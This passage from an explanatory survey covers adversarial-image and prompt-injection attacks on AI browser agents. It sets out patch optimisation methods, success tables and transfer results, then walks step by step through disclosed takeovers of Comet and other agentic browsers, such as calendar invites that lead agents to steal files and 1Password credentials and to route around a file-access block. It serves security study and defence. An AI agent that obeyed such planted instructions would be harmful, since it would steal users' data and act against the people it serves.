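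Processing the screenshot before the model sees it can also block the gradient. Many agents resize the screenshot, and some run software that draws numbered boxes on it. Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *MIP against Agent*, replaced the resizing step with a smooth approximation. They put the patch where no box would overlap it and checked periodically whether the altered pixels had caused the software to draw a box there. In their experiments, the software never drew one.

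### A wallpaper and a social media post

The "MIP" in the paper's title stands for malicious image patch. The paper appeared in 2025 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Aichberger and colleagues attacked an agent in Windows Agent Arena, a test environment for agents that operate Windows. The agent used Meta's open 11-billion-parameter model, Llama 3.2 Vision, and could run Python code the model wrote. The researchers put one kind of patch in the centre of the desktop wallpaper and another in the image of a post on the social network Bluesky. Each covered roughly a seventh of the screen.

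Each patch was optimised to make the model write a complete short program. One program (33 tokens) caused a memory overflow, and the other (52 tokens) opened a pornographic website, which stood in for any site an attacker might choose. Aichberger and colleagues found that attacks that only steer the agent towards a harmful goal often fail because the agent can't work out the program by itself.

The table shows how often the model's output exactly matched the target string. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At 0 the model always picks the most likely token, and at 1 it samples tokens according to their probabilities. Each range covers both patch locations and both programs.

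| Patch trained on | Tested on | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request, one screen | The same request and screen | 100% | 100% |
| One request, one screen | New requests, same screen | 57–100% | 31–66% |
| One request, one screen | Same request, new screens | 0% | 0% |
| 12 requests, 12 screens | New requests and new screens | 100% | 75–90% |
| 12 requests, 12 screens | New requests and screens, different box-drawing software | 40–98% | 24–71% |

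A patch trained on one screen failed completely on any other, but a patch trained on 12 screens worked on new ones. The general patches needed 20,000 optimisation steps on the desktop and 28,000 on Bluesky, compared with 600 and 3,000 for patches trained on one request and one screen.

The rates fall at temperature 1 partly because the model must sample every token of a long string correctly. Aichberger and colleagues trained each patch until every token of the target had a probability above 99%. If each token's probability were exactly 99%, a 52-token string would appear about 59% of the time (0.99⁵²). At temperature 0, the same patch would produce the string every time.

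The new screens changed what surrounded the patch but not its position. On the desktop, the icons moved but never covered the patch. On Bluesky, the other posts changed, but the attacker's post always came first. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the attack would work from a post halfway down the feed.

Agents usually encounter an image partway through a task. To test the attack under this condition, the researchers asked the agent to start from an empty desktop and summarise the latest content on Bluesky, which took it up to ten steps to reach. They then added the patch to screenshots of the site. On new screens at temperature 0, the model wrote the memory-overflow program 67% of the time and the website program 42% of the time. Both rates were 100% when the agent started on the page, so the record of earlier steps in the model's input weakened the attack.

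Aichberger and colleagues also describe a possible computer worm, in which a hijacked agent reposts the patch and other agents then see it. The worm is plausible but undemonstrated, since neither of the two programs they tested posts anything.

All these rates count a matching string as a success. The agent in this environment runs the code its model writes, so an exact match would probably have caused the harm, but the rates are not based on a check of the machine afterwards.

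### From the right text to a changed machine

Liu and colleagues gave agents a harmless task that led to a web page containing a patch. They then recorded what the model wrote, what the parser accepted and what had changed on the computer at the end. Their study, AgentHijack, is separate from the benchmark of everyday disturbances of the same name.

The study includes 15 attacker goals, divided equally among exposing private data, altering files, and deleting or disabling things the user needs. Examples include copying a private login key into the attacker's folder, adding an unauthorised shortcut to the terminal's settings, and stopping a VPN service. The researchers combined these goals with four harmless tasks and two web pages (a GitHub project page and an imitation of the Chinese technical blogging site CSDN) to make 120 cases for each of five models, or 600 in total. They tested each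 model with patches optimised on that same model.

| Model | Wrote the target string | Parser accepted the action | Machine changed as intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 107 (89.2%) | 80 (66.7%) | 67 (55.8%) |
| Aguvis-7B | 100 (83.3%) | 60 (50.0%) | 30 (25.0%) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 85 (70.8%) | 52 (43.3%) | 17 (14.2%) |
| EvoCUA-8B | 95 (79.2%) | 60 (50.0%) | 8 (6.7%) |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 120 (100%) | 30 (25.0%) | 0 (0%) |
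| All five | 507 (84.5%) | 282 (47.0%) | 122 (20.3%) |

No attack on UI-TARS-1.5-7B succeeded, although a study that counted only strings would have ranked it as the most vulnerable model. The model tended to click in the wrong place or repeat the same actions. EvoCUA-8B often kept inspecting the page instead of acting, and Aguvis-7B produced explanations or broken fragments of commands. These failures protect the user only by accident, as in WASP.

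The overall success rate of 20.3% depends heavily on Qwen3.5-4B, which accounts for 67 of the 122 successes. Without it, the rate would be 11.5% (55 of 480). The larger Qwen3.5-9B was much harder to attack, but one pair of models isn't enough to show that size was the reason.

Some of the drop from 507 to 282 may have happened before the parser received anything. The paper is inconsistent about how it counted the strings, describing the string rate in one place as an offline measure taken on stored screenshots and in another as a count over the live runs. It also describes cases in which the model wrote the string offline but only produced a stray click on the live page. Liu and colleagues note that cropping, compression and small layout changes alter the patch before it reaches the model.

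The researchers also tested how sensitive the patches were to position. With the patch exactly where they had trained it, the model wrote the target string in 11 of 12 trials. When they moved it to eight surrounding positions, with 12 trials at each, the model never wrote the string. Random patches did not reliably produce it either, so the effect depended on both the specific pixels and their position. An attacker who controls a page can fix an image's position, but a different window size, zoom level or scroll position might break the attack.

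The harmless tasks also made the attacker's job easier. All four required the agent to open a terminal and write something, such as the installed version of Python, so the attack only had to change what the agent typed. The study doesn't show whether the same patches would make an agent open a terminal while it was shopping or reading email. The private-data goals were also limited, because an attack counted as successful once the file or its contents had been copied elsewhere on the same machine. Sending the data to the attacker would have taken further steps.

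Even so, a user could easily miss the harm when an attack succeeds. In one successful run, the agent saw the page, opened a terminal and copied the target file, then went back to the user's task of preparing to install a program, so someone who looked only at the finished task would see nothing wrong.

### Between the page and the screenshot

The colours on a page can also change before the agent sees them. Each type of monitor has a colour profile that adjusts colours for its screen. Wang, Bloch and colleagues (2025) explain in *EnvInjection* that a screenshot captures the adjusted colours, so a perturbation made of tiny colour differences may not survive. The adjustment has no usable gradient, so the researchers trained a neural network to approximate it for each monitor and computed gradients through the network. Later versions of the paper call the attack WebInject.

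The researchers tested the attack on 212 real web pages and 500 generated ones, using five open models with 4 to 11 billion parameters. The target was usually a click at a randomly chosen point on the screen, and an attempt counted as a success only if the model output that exact click. The attack succeeded between 96.3% and 97.5% of the time, depending on the model. When they instead optimised the perturbation on the screenshot and added it straight to the page, ignoring the colour adjustment, the success rate was zero on all five models.

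Despite that zero, some attacks work without imitating the monitor. Liu and colleagues trained their patches on screenshots, without a model of the colour profile, and many still worked on live pages. Their agents ran in virtual machines, which may have changed the colours less than the monitors in the other study did. How much the rendering step matters probably depends on the display, but neither study compares enough set-ups to confirm this.

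WebInject also requires a powerful attacker. Its perturbation can cover most of the visible page, and a script has to add it, so the attacker must own the site or have broken into it. Someone with that much control can often harm users without hijacking an agent, as WASP argues about pop-ups. WebInject gives the attacker concealment, because the page looks normal to human visitors. Wang, Bloch and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption of attacker control may not hold for highly trusted sites such as Amazon.

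WebInject was also compared with pop-ups containing readable instructions. The most effective pop-up worked 34.5% of the time on Llama 3.2 and less than 15% on each of the other four models. Pop-ups worked far more often in the 2024 study, which used different models, wording and tasks, so the WebInject comparison does not show that optimised images are generally more effective than readable text.

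### Images that still work when they move

An attacker who sells on a shopping site can upload a product photograph but can't choose where it will appear in the search results, so an image that works in only one position is nearly useless. The product's position also determines which coordinates the attacker needs the model to output.

Seip and Hein (2026), in *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, avoid the problem by not aiming for a particular click. Their method, PRAC, targets attention scores, the internal numbers that set how much each part of the input contributes to the next token. The attacker adjusts the product image to maximise the average of

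log [A(t, product) / A(t, screen)]

where *A(t, product)* is the total attention from output token *t* to the part of the screenshot showing the attacker's product, and *A(t, screen)* is the total attention from that token to the whole screenshot. A ratio of 1 would mean that all the visual attention goes to the product. The average covers every position in the product grid and many different sets of competing products. It includes only the tokens and parts of the model that draw substantially on the screenshot.

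The main test used an imitation shop page with five products, and no colour value could change by more than 8. Without an attack, agents chose the target product 20.7% of the time, close to the 20% expected by chance. With PRAC, they chose it 83.7% of the time, averaged over four open models and five system prompts. The researchers also tried optimising the image to make the model produce a target string in which it reasons its way to the product. Agents then chose the product 61.1% of the time, even though this version was also trained across all positions. With a visible instruction written on the photograph, they chose it only 35.5% of the time.

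Kimi-VL chose the target at least 96% of the time under every type of system prompt, while EvoCUA's rate ranged from 64% to 75%. Changing the wording of the user's request made almost no difference. Two defensive system prompts helped only a little. The largest improvement was for Qwen3-VL, which then chose the target 66.6% of the time, down from 93.3%.

A second test used an imitation booking site with eight listings, where the attacker's image was smaller and the agent could also compare details such as price and rating. PRAC raised the target's average share of bookings from 11.2% to 50.5%. The share under attack again varied widely by model, from 25.5% for GLM-4.6V to 89.4% for Qwen3-VL.

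WebMirage also trains its image across different positions and neighbouring items, but it trains the image to make the agent output the command that selects the attacker's item. An agent might label the same product 3 on one visit and 7 on the next, so the method recalculates the label for every training page. The researchers tested agents on 13 public websites and one test site, and counted a success only if the browser carried out the intended click. They used only tasks where the agent had chosen a different item before the attack, so each success meant that the agent had changed its choice.

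The average success rate was 91.9%. When the attacker's item moved or its neighbours changed to an arrangement not seen in training, the rate fell by 1.6 to 8.1 percentage points, depending on the model and the kind of site. In a more demanding test on shopping pages, with three shifts of position and new neighbours, it was 80.0%. The attack was weakest on home-services sites, probably because the photographs were smaller. The rate there was between 69% and 80% on arrangements seen in training. Once an agent had selected the attacker's item, it usually completed the purchase or booking.

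Earlier attacks averaged at most 17.4% when the WebMirage researchers measured them in the same way. That gap probably exaggerates how much the new method adds, because the older attacks had to be adapted to a task they were not designed for, and the strongest one kept aiming for a fixed label even when the item's label had changed. Seip and Hein's result of 61.1% for an ordinary target string shows that a simpler attack can do much better when it is trained across positions.

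Images that change position on the screen have so far only influenced which item an agent chooses on a page. A shopping agent is going to click one of the products anyway, so the image only has to change which one. An agent is much less likely to run a terminal command to begin with, and the patches that triggered one in these studies stayed in a fixed place.

An attack that changes which product an agent buys may be less serious than one that steals a file, but it is also harder to detect. A monitor could flag an agent that opens a terminal while reading a blog. A purchase looks less suspicious because the user asked for one, and the attacker's product may well have been a reasonable choice.

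### What the attacker needs

In all of these studies, the attacker computes the image using a model's weights. Most of the models are small, at 4 to 11 billion parameters, although Aichberger and colleagues also trained a patch that worked on a 90-billion-parameter version of Llama. The best-known agentic browsers, including ChatGPT Atlas and Claude for Chrome, use models whose weights are not public. An attacker would have to compute the image on a different model, and such images usually lose most of their effect on models unrelated to the one they were computed on. The more immediate risk is to companies that build agents on open models. Seip and Hein note that Qwen3-VL, GLM-4.6V and Kimi-VL have licences that allow commercial use.

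The attacker also has to know something about the page. The requirements differ between the studies, as do the limits on how visible the image may be:

| Study | Largest change to a colour value | Position of the image | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aichberger and colleagues | 25 | Fixed; surroundings vary | The exact target string |
| Liu and colleagues | About 32 | Fixed on each page | A changed machine, with strings and parsed actions reported separately |
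| Wang, Bloch and colleagues | 16 | Fixed across most of one page | The exact target action in the model's output |
| Seip and Hein | 8 | Any position in a known grid | Selection of the target product |
| WebMirage | 16 | Any similar slot on a known type of page | The intended click in the browser |

The limits on colour change are only a rough guide to whether a person would notice. A change of 8 may be visible on a plain white background and invisible on a patterned shirt. For this reason, Aichberger and colleagues lowered the limit towards the edges of their wallpaper patch, so it averaged about 3 across the patch.

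An attacker must also get the image onto a real site intact. WebMirage replaced a photograph inside the researchers' own browser instead of uploading an image to the public websites. This was the responsible way to run the test, but it skipped any resizing or compression that a site applies to uploads. In PRAC's tests, JPEG compression and blurring substantially reduced the success rate. An attacker who knows which compression a site uses can prepare for it, and Seip and Hein recovered much of the lost success rate by including JPEG compression in the optimisation.

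Aichberger and colleagues argue that if hundreds of millions of people used agents, a success rate of one in a million would still compromise hundreds of computers. That rate is only illustrative, because none of these experiments measured how many agents run a vulnerable model or how often the image would appear on their screens undamaged and in the right place.

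## Whether an adversarial image works on other models

Most commercial agents run on models with secret weights, so an attacker has to build the image on a similar model with public weights, called a surrogate, and hope it also works on the target. If it does, researchers say the image transfers.

In most published tests, adversarial images do not transfer reliably to other models, so the success rates above 90% on open models don't reliably indicate the risk to commercial agents. The results depend heavily on the attacker's goal. Attackers have had more success changing how a model describes a picture than making it write a particular command.

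### What a surrogate shares with its target

A vision-language model usually has an image encoder, which converts a picture into lists of numbers, and a language model, which processes those numbers along with the text. Developers of open models often take the encoder from CLIP, a family of public models trained to convert a picture and its description into similar numbers. Two models with the same encoder, or with encoders trained in similar ways, may misread an altered picture in the same way.

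*Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Agents* (Wu, Koh and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea on commercial models. Its benchmark, VisualWebArena-Adv, has 200 tasks on imitation shopping, classifieds and forum sites. The attacker can alter one picture on the site, changing each colour value by at most 16 out of 256. The aim is either to give the agent a false impression of an item (an "illusion"), such as that a planter holds more plants than its rivals, or to give it a different task (a "misdirection"), such as posting a comment the user never asked for.

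One of their two attacks targets LLaVA, a smaller open model that captions each picture before the commercial model acts. Commercial models did better on these sites with those captions. Since the attacker has LLaVA's weights, they can compute a picture that makes it write a false caption or one containing an order. The commercial model then receives that caption as text.

The other attack targets the commercial model's own view of the picture, using four public CLIP models as surrogates:

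maximise over δ: Σᵢ [cos(Eᵢ(x + δ), Tᵢ(y⁺)) − cos(Eᵢ(x + δ), Tᵢ(y⁻))], subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 16/256

Here *x* is the original picture and δ is the change to it. *Eᵢ* and *Tᵢ* are the image and text encoders of the *i*th CLIP model, and cos measures how similar their outputs are. The attacker chooses δ to make the picture's encoding more similar to that of a false description, *y⁺*, and less similar to that of the true one, *y⁻*. The formula doesn't include the agent's output, so the attacker needn't know which button number or coordinates that output will have to contain.

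The table shows how often each attack achieved its goal.

| Model | Captioner attack, illusion | Captioner attack, misdirection | CLIP attack, illusion, model writes its own captions | CLIP attack, illusion, no captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 75% | 57% | 43% | 21% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 56% | 28% | 32% | 12% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 58% | 45% | 26% | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 48% | 11% | 34% | 18% |

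In the captioner columns, the agent went wrong because it relied on LLaVA's text, even where that text contradicted the picture. These results are not evidence that the pictures transfer. When the researchers showed the same pictures directly to GPT-4V, it described 95% of them accurately and never produced the attacker's caption. A company that keeps its main model secret can still expose its agent to attack by adding an open model.

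The CLIP columns do measure transfer. Even Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google describes as multimodal from the beginning, was affected. The attacks succeeded more often when each model wrote its own captions, looking at every picture separately instead of as a small part of a screenshot. These captions also raised GPT-4V's success on the user's own tasks from 60% to 77%.

These rates come from tests that favoured the attacker. Wu and colleagues kept only tasks that their best agent could complete, and started each agent on the page with the altered picture. *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, a revised version of the paper published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, gives lower figures. The captioner attack succeeded 67% of the time on GPT-4V and 31% on GPT-4o. The CLIP attack on GPT-4o succeeded 19% of the time with the model's own captions and 10% without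 captions. All four figures fit the table if illusions made up about 56% of the tasks and the CLIP attack never achieved a misdirection. The figures are therefore probably lower because they pool both kinds of goal, not because the agents had become more robust.

### What helped the CLIP attack

When the false description concerned something visible, such as an object or a colour, 71% of the pictures made with several surrogates caused GPT-4V to give an equivalent description. With only one CLIP model as the surrogate, the figure was between 9% and 31%, depending on the model. Leaving out the true description, *y⁻*, reduced the 71% to 46%.

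Pictures optimised at a resolution of 180 pixels also transferred better than larger ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that a larger picture offers more ways to exploit quirks that the CLIP models don't share with the target. The resolution at which GPT-4V received the finished picture made little difference, so a site that resized it would not necessarily have stopped the attack.

The attack's success also depended on what surrounded the picture. In a simplified test, the researchers placed the altered picture beside three ordinary ones and asked the model to choose the one that matched the false description. With a large picture in a small screenshot and no accompanying text, the attack worked 55% of the time. With a small picture in a large screenshot, next to text about the original item, it worked 13% of the time. That is below the 25% expected from random choice, so the text evidently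 helped the model reject the false description. Real shopping pages tend to have small pictures and plenty of text.

The attack also used some feedback from models. The researchers saved candidate pictures during the optimisation, asked vision-language models to describe them, and kept the one whose description was closest to the intended false one. An attacker with access to a commercial model could do the same without its weights, but someone who published the first candidate would probably have less success.

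### A patch that failed on a close relative

The malicious image patches of Aichberger and colleagues had a much more exact goal, since they had to make the agent's model write a complete program word for word. To see whether one patch could work on several models, the researchers optimised it on three versions of Llama 3.2 Vision at once. They used the 11-billion-parameter model with and without instruction tuning, and the 90-billion-parameter model with instruction tuning. The optimisation took about 74,000 steps, compared with 20,000 for a patch that targeted a single model.

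At temperature 0, the patch made all three models write the program every time, and even at temperature 1 the rate never fell below 91%. On the untuned 90-billion-parameter version, which was left out of the optimisation, the rate was zero at every temperature, even with the requests and screens used in training. That model was closely related to the other three and the same size as one of them, so a patch that works on a whole set of models may still fail on a similar model outside that set.

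The program did become slightly more likely on the new model, but not enough to produce a single exact match. A long target string makes partial transfer look like complete failure. If a transferred patch made each of the program's 33 tokens 90% likely, the model would write the whole program only about 3% of the time at temperature 1 (0.9³³). At 80% per token, the rate would be about 0.06%. An attacker who wants the model to describe a black phone as white doesn't have this problem, because any answer that means "white" will do.

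### Why earlier results disagree

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, searched on a large scale for images that make many different models comply with harmful requests. They found broad transfer very hard to achieve. Images sometimes transferred between models that started from identical weights and differed only in the amount or content of later training, but not between models trained in one stage and models trained in two. The researchers take this as a sign that how the encoder's output enters the language model is critical.

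Other researchers report much better transfer, such as the 71% result on GPT-4V, when the attacker only wants to change how a model describes an image. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) describes its method as highly transferable to leading commercial models. The method alters an image so that models treat it like another image the attacker chooses, using only open surrogate models and no queries to the targets during optimisation.

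The attacks' different goals may explain part of the disagreement, since a wrong description is a smaller change than a harmful answer, but the method of computing the image also matters. Both attacks in VisualWebArena-Adv tried to create illusions in the same four commercial models, with each model writing its own captions. The captioner attack, which optimised for a particular caption on LLaVA, succeeded 5% to 6% of the time. The CLIP attack, which optimised for similarity of meaning on four encoders, succeeded 26% to 43% of the time, at least four times as often.

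A later result on jailbreaks also counts against an explanation based only on goals. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports images that transfer to other models, and attributes earlier failures to cross-entropy, the token-by-token loss that attackers normally use to make a model write a chosen string. Small changes to the image can change this loss sharply, so the optimisation settles on an image that works only on the surrogate. The paper's method restricts which images the attacker can use and gives weight to the meaning of the target text.

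Schaeffer and colleagues had already doubted that adding surrogate models would be enough to fix poor transfer, which they suspected was partly due to the attacker's freedom to change so many pixels. Wu and colleagues' success with smaller pictures is consistent with that suspicion. The attacker's goal also limits the choice of method. A seller can express "this planter has five plants" as a description and optimise the image for its meaning. A terminal command has to be exact to run, which pushes the attacker towards optimising for exact wording, the kind of target that transfers worst.

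This explanation fits the results but is not firmly established, because the studies used different models and measures of success. The CLIP and captioner attacks also differed in the number of surrogates and the resolution, as well as in the loss.

### Transfer between web agents in 2026

In *MIRAGE*, Dai, Ma and colleagues (2026) let the attacker control a region of about 300 by 300 pixels, such as an advertisement slot, on an otherwise trustworthy page. Their method uses an image-generating model to produce a natural-looking picture, then adjusts mainly its darkest pixels to make the agent choose the action the attacker wants next. They tested it on saved screenshots for 163 tasks across 137 real websites.

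The main agent, SeeAct, first describes its next action and then matches that description to an element on the page. When the attacker had access to the model's weights, the attack changed the description in 95.0% to 98.3% of cases and succeeded at both stages in 70.2% to 97.2%, depending on which of four open models the agent used.

Almost all of that success disappeared on other models. Transfer rates averaged 10.5% across pairs of source and target models. Images computed on LLaVA worked 8.4% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 13.2% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison attacks that used plain readable text averaged between 8.9% and 9.7%, so an attacker without the target's weights would have gained very little by computing an image.

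Neither of the study's measures required the target sentence word for word, so strict scoring probably isn't the main reason for the drop. But the method uses the token-by-token loss, which may have tied the images closely to their surrogate models. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the need for gradients limits the attack on closed models and propose using CLIP features to improve transfer.

An attacker might still prefer an optimised image because people are less likely to notice it. The researchers showed 30 participants pairs of screenshots, one from MIRAGE and one from another attack, and asked which looked malicious. They chose the MIRAGE screenshot in 22 of 300 comparisons, according to the paper's table of votes. But they were always comparing it with another attack, often one with conspicuous text, so the test doesn't show that people would overlook the image on its own.

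*Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* reports that WebMirage's images also work on models that weren't used to optimise them. The attack's 91.9% average is a white-box result, which the paper presents as a worst case for agents built on open models.

Low transfer rates protect users less if the attacker can test images before publishing them. If each image had an independent 10.5% chance of working, an attacker who tested 20 would have about an 89% chance of finding at least one that worked (1 − 0.895²⁰). In practice the chances would not be independent, since some pages and tasks are harder to attack than others. An image that works once may well work again. In Wu and colleagues' tests, CLIP attacks that had succeeded once succeeded again for a different user request on the same page 56% to 70% of the time.

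### Text that appears when the image shrinks

Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes an attack that needs no surrogate model. Many AI systems shrink large images before passing them to the model. The security firm made images that look harmless at full size but reveal written instructions when shrunk.

Software that shrinks an image computes each pixel of the small image as a weighted average of pixels in the large one. In simplified notation, *y = Ax*, where *x* is the large image, *y* is the small one and *A* contains the weights. The attacker looks for an image *x′* that is close to *x* but has legible text in its shrunken version, *Ax′*. If the software reduces the width and height by a factor of four, the large image has 16 pixels for each pixel in the small one. Many different large images therefore produce the same small one, and the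 attacker can pick one that looks ordinary.

The weights in *A* belong to the resizing software, not the model. A talk abstract published by AI Tinkerers, which hosts events for developers, says the text appears only under a specific shrinking algorithm. The attacker therefore has to know or guess which one a product uses. *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), a Black Hat Europe talk abstract, says test patterns can identify vulnerable systems.

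An image made this way could work on two unrelated models that use the same resizing step, but could fail on either model if the resizing step were different. The model also has to follow the instructions that resizing reveals, so its resistance to ordinary prompt injection matters as much as it would for visible text.

Trail of Bits used the attack to extract user data through Gemini CLI, Google's command-line tool. The firm also lists Vertex AI Studio, Gemini's web and programming interfaces, Google Assistant and the AI service Genspark as exploitable. These demonstrations show that the attack can work on real products, but not how often it succeeds. SecurityWeek notes that in some cases, particularly on the command line, the user never sees the shrunken image, so can't notice the text.

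Developers can address the mismatch without retraining the model. According to CyberInsider's *Invisible image hack tricks AI tools into leaking sensitive user data*, Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, or at least showing users the image the model will receive. The firm also recommends asking users to confirm sensitive actions, which would help against other injections too.

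The attack may be harder against an agent that works from screenshots. When someone sends an image file to an assistant, the attacker controls every pixel that gets resized. On a web page, the browser first draws the image at the size the layout requires, and the agent's software may then shrink the whole screenshot. The attacker would have to predict both steps and the image's position on the screen.

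### Which commercial agents have published results

Researchers have mostly tested commercial models inside research agents, not inside the products people use. In the studies that report transfer rates for named commercial models, the newest OpenAI model is GPT-5.4 and the newest Google model is Gemini 2.5 Pro. The only Anthropic model is Claude 3 Opus, from 2024. None of those rates was measured on ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, Claude for Chrome or Chrome with Gemini.

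Trail of Bits did test finished products, but its list doesn't include any of those four browsers either. The result for Gemini CLI may not hold for Chrome with Gemini, even if the underlying models are similar, because the browser may prepare images differently.

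## Disclosed takeovers of agentic browsers without a click

Security researchers have taken over several publicly available agentic browsers, including Comet and ChatGPT Atlas. In most cases, the user asked for something routine, such as accepting a meeting or summarising recent emails, and the agent also carried out the attacker's instructions. Using their own test accounts, the researchers obtained files, passwords and the contents of an inbox.

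Each of these case reports shows that an attack worked on a particular product at a particular time. Most come from companies with a commercial interest in the findings. Brave makes a browser that competes with the ones it tests, and Zenity, which produced the largest set of findings, sells security for AI agents. The demonstrations are still credible, since some of the affected companies confirmed the problem or changed their products in response. But Zenity's summaries for a general audience sometimes leave out conditions that its technical posts include.

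### Text too faint for people to notice

Perplexity's Comet browser lets a user take a screenshot of a web page and ask questions about it. In October 2025, Brave showed that an attacker could use this feature to give the assistant instructions. The researchers put instructions in an image in light blue text on a yellow background, so faint that a person would probably miss them. When the user took a screenshot, Comet extracted the text and passed it to the model along with the user's question. The model then followed the hidden instructions using its browser tools. Brave suspected that Comet extracted the text with optical character recognition but could not confirm this because Comet's code is not public.

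Like the image-scaling attack, this one exploits a difference between what a person sees and what the model receives, and the attacker doesn't need the model's weights. However, the user has to take a screenshot of a page that contains the attack. Brave found that attacking Fellou, a lesser-known agentic browser, required less from the user. Fellou showed some resistance to hidden instructions, but when a user asked it to open a page, it sent the page's visible text to the model, and that text could override the user's request.

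Brave reported the Comet flaw on 1 October and published the details on 21 October. Its timeline lists no fix or reply from Perplexity, but 20 days is a short time for either. Zenity initially allowed Perplexity 90 days for a later report. Earlier in 2025, Brave had found that Comet followed instructions in pages it was summarising. According to Beebom's *Perplexity’s Comet AI Browser Can Be Hijacked Through Malicious Instructions*, Perplexity patched that flaw within days, but Brave retested it and found the patch incomplete.

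### A calendar invite that leads to the user's files

PleaseFix is Zenity's name for a family of attacks on Comet, Atlas, Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, and Microsoft Edge with Copilot. The name refers to ClickFix, a trick in which a web page shows a person a fake error and persuades them to paste in a command that supposedly fixes it. Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* explains that a PleaseFix attacker persuades the agent instead of the person.

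Zenity published the first cases in March 2026. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes how its researchers stole a file from a Comet user's computer:

1. The attacker sends a calendar invite for a job interview. The meeting details are at the top, and the instructions for the agent are far below them, where few people would scroll.
2. The user asks Comet to accept the meeting.
3. Comet reads the whole description and follows a link in it to the attacker's website, which it opens in the background while the user still sees the calendar.
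4. The website presents a search through the user's folders as part of accepting the meeting.
5. Comet finds a file, opens it and reads it. In the test, the file contained dummy passwords.
6. Comet opens a web address that has the file's contents written into it, and the attacker's server records them.

Comet could reach the files because browsers can open local folders. In an ordinary browser, this happens only when the user chooses to do it, for example by typing in the folder's address, but in Comet the model decided whether the task required it.

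Zenity Labs call the technique "intent collision". The agent combines the user's request and the attacker's instructions into a single plan, with no reliable way to tell them apart. The attacker describes opening files as necessary for the user's request, rather than ordering the agent to steal anything. The "session expired" box in the television example worked similarly. Intent collision is therefore better understood as an effective way to write a prompt injection than as a separate kind of flaw.

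The researchers also extracted Comet's system prompt and imitated the format of its internal messages and page controls, which made the planted text look more authoritative. In one version of the attack, Comet displayed a warning only after it had sent the data. When the whole attack ran in the background, the user saw no warning.

### From the invite to a password vault

In September 2025, Perplexity announced a partnership with 1Password, a password manager whose browser extension Comet users could install. A second Zenity Labs post with the main title *PerplexedBrowser* shows how an attacker could use a calendar invite to get the user's saved passwords.

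When unlocked, the extension can sign the user in to 1Password's website automatically. In the configuration Zenity Labs tested, it stayed unlocked for up to eight hours by default. After the user asked Comet to handle the meeting, the agent went to the website, searched the vault for a login, revealed the password and sent it to the attacker inside a web address. It then returned to the calendar and reported that the task was complete.

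In a more serious version, Comet changed the password of the 1Password account itself. It also collected the account's email address and Secret Key, a code that 1Password requires to sign in on a new device. The attacker could use these and the new password to open the vault on another device and lock the user out.

This takeover worked only if the account had no multi-factor authentication, such as a code from the user's phone. That protection would have stopped the attacker from signing in, but the agent could still have read passwords from the open vault. Zenity's summary mentions the full takeover but not this condition.

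1Password concluded in November 2025 that its product had no vulnerability. In the company's public response, *Security advisory for AI-assisted browsing interactions with the 1Password browser extension*, Hall and Sen (2026) call the problem an "ecosystem-level risk" and write that it does not break 1Password's encryption or sign-in system. This is accurate, because the agent used a session the user had already opened. They add that the extension fills passwords only on matching websites and provides only one item at a time. These limits would not have stopped the theft, because Comet read the password on 1Password's own website, and one password can be enough to do serious harm. Hall and Sen acknowledge that an assistant in this position could view items and change settings.

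Both companies added protections. 1Password gave users a way to turn off automatic sign-in. Perplexity improved its detection of injections, made the agent ask for confirmation more often and let users block it from particular websites. Zenity Labs considers the website block the strongest of Perplexity's measures because it would have prevented the whole attack on 1Password. But users have to set up the block themselves, and 1Password left automatic sign-in on by default. The Decoder's *A calendar invite is all it took to hijack Perplexity's Comet browser* notes that users who don't change these settings remain exposed.

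### Perplexity's file block and the two ways around it

Perplexity dealt with the theft of local files differently, by preventing the agent from opening them. The work took nearly four months:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 October 2025 | Zenity reports the file theft to Perplexity |
| 21 November 2025 | Bugcrowd, a service that handles vulnerability reports, raises its severity rating to P1 |
| 4 December 2025 | Perplexity acknowledges the flaw and says it is working on a fix |
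| 23 January 2026 | Perplexity issues a fix |
| 27 January 2026 | Zenity confirms that the original route is closed but reports a way around the fix |
| 11 February 2026 | Perplexity issues another patch |
| 13 February 2026 | Zenity tests the patch and confirms that it works |

With the fix, Comet's code blocks the agent from opening local files, whatever the model decides, though the user can still open them. Zenity Labs call this kind of limit, enforced by ordinary code, a hard boundary. A soft boundary depends instead on a model's judgement, for example about whether a page looks malicious.

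The hard boundary added in January still had gaps, because it blocked only the usual form of a file's address and browsers accept others. Zenity got around it with a form that displays a file's source. After Perplexity blocked that form, Zenity found that adding a suffix to a file's address could also bypass the filter. Zenity reported this bypass too, but its summary gives no date for the discovery or the repair. In August 2026, SC Media reported that Perplexity had fixed the flaw that gave Comet access to local files.

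Zenity concludes from the bypasses that as long as an agent follows untrusted instructions, "there is almost always another way to the same destination". That is a fair warning about injection in general, since blocking file access did not protect the password vault, but it is too pessimistic about file access alone. Each bypass exploited a specific mistake that Perplexity could reproduce and correct. Checking the file the browser is about to open, instead of the spelling of its address, would also be harder to evade. If that check is complete, it protects the files even when the model follows all of the attacker's instructions.

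### An email to a Claude in Chrome user

Zenity's chief technology officer, Michael Bargury, presented further cases on 5 August 2026 at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas. One concerned Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's extension that lets Claude operate the user's browser. The extension includes a tool that runs JavaScript on whatever page is open.

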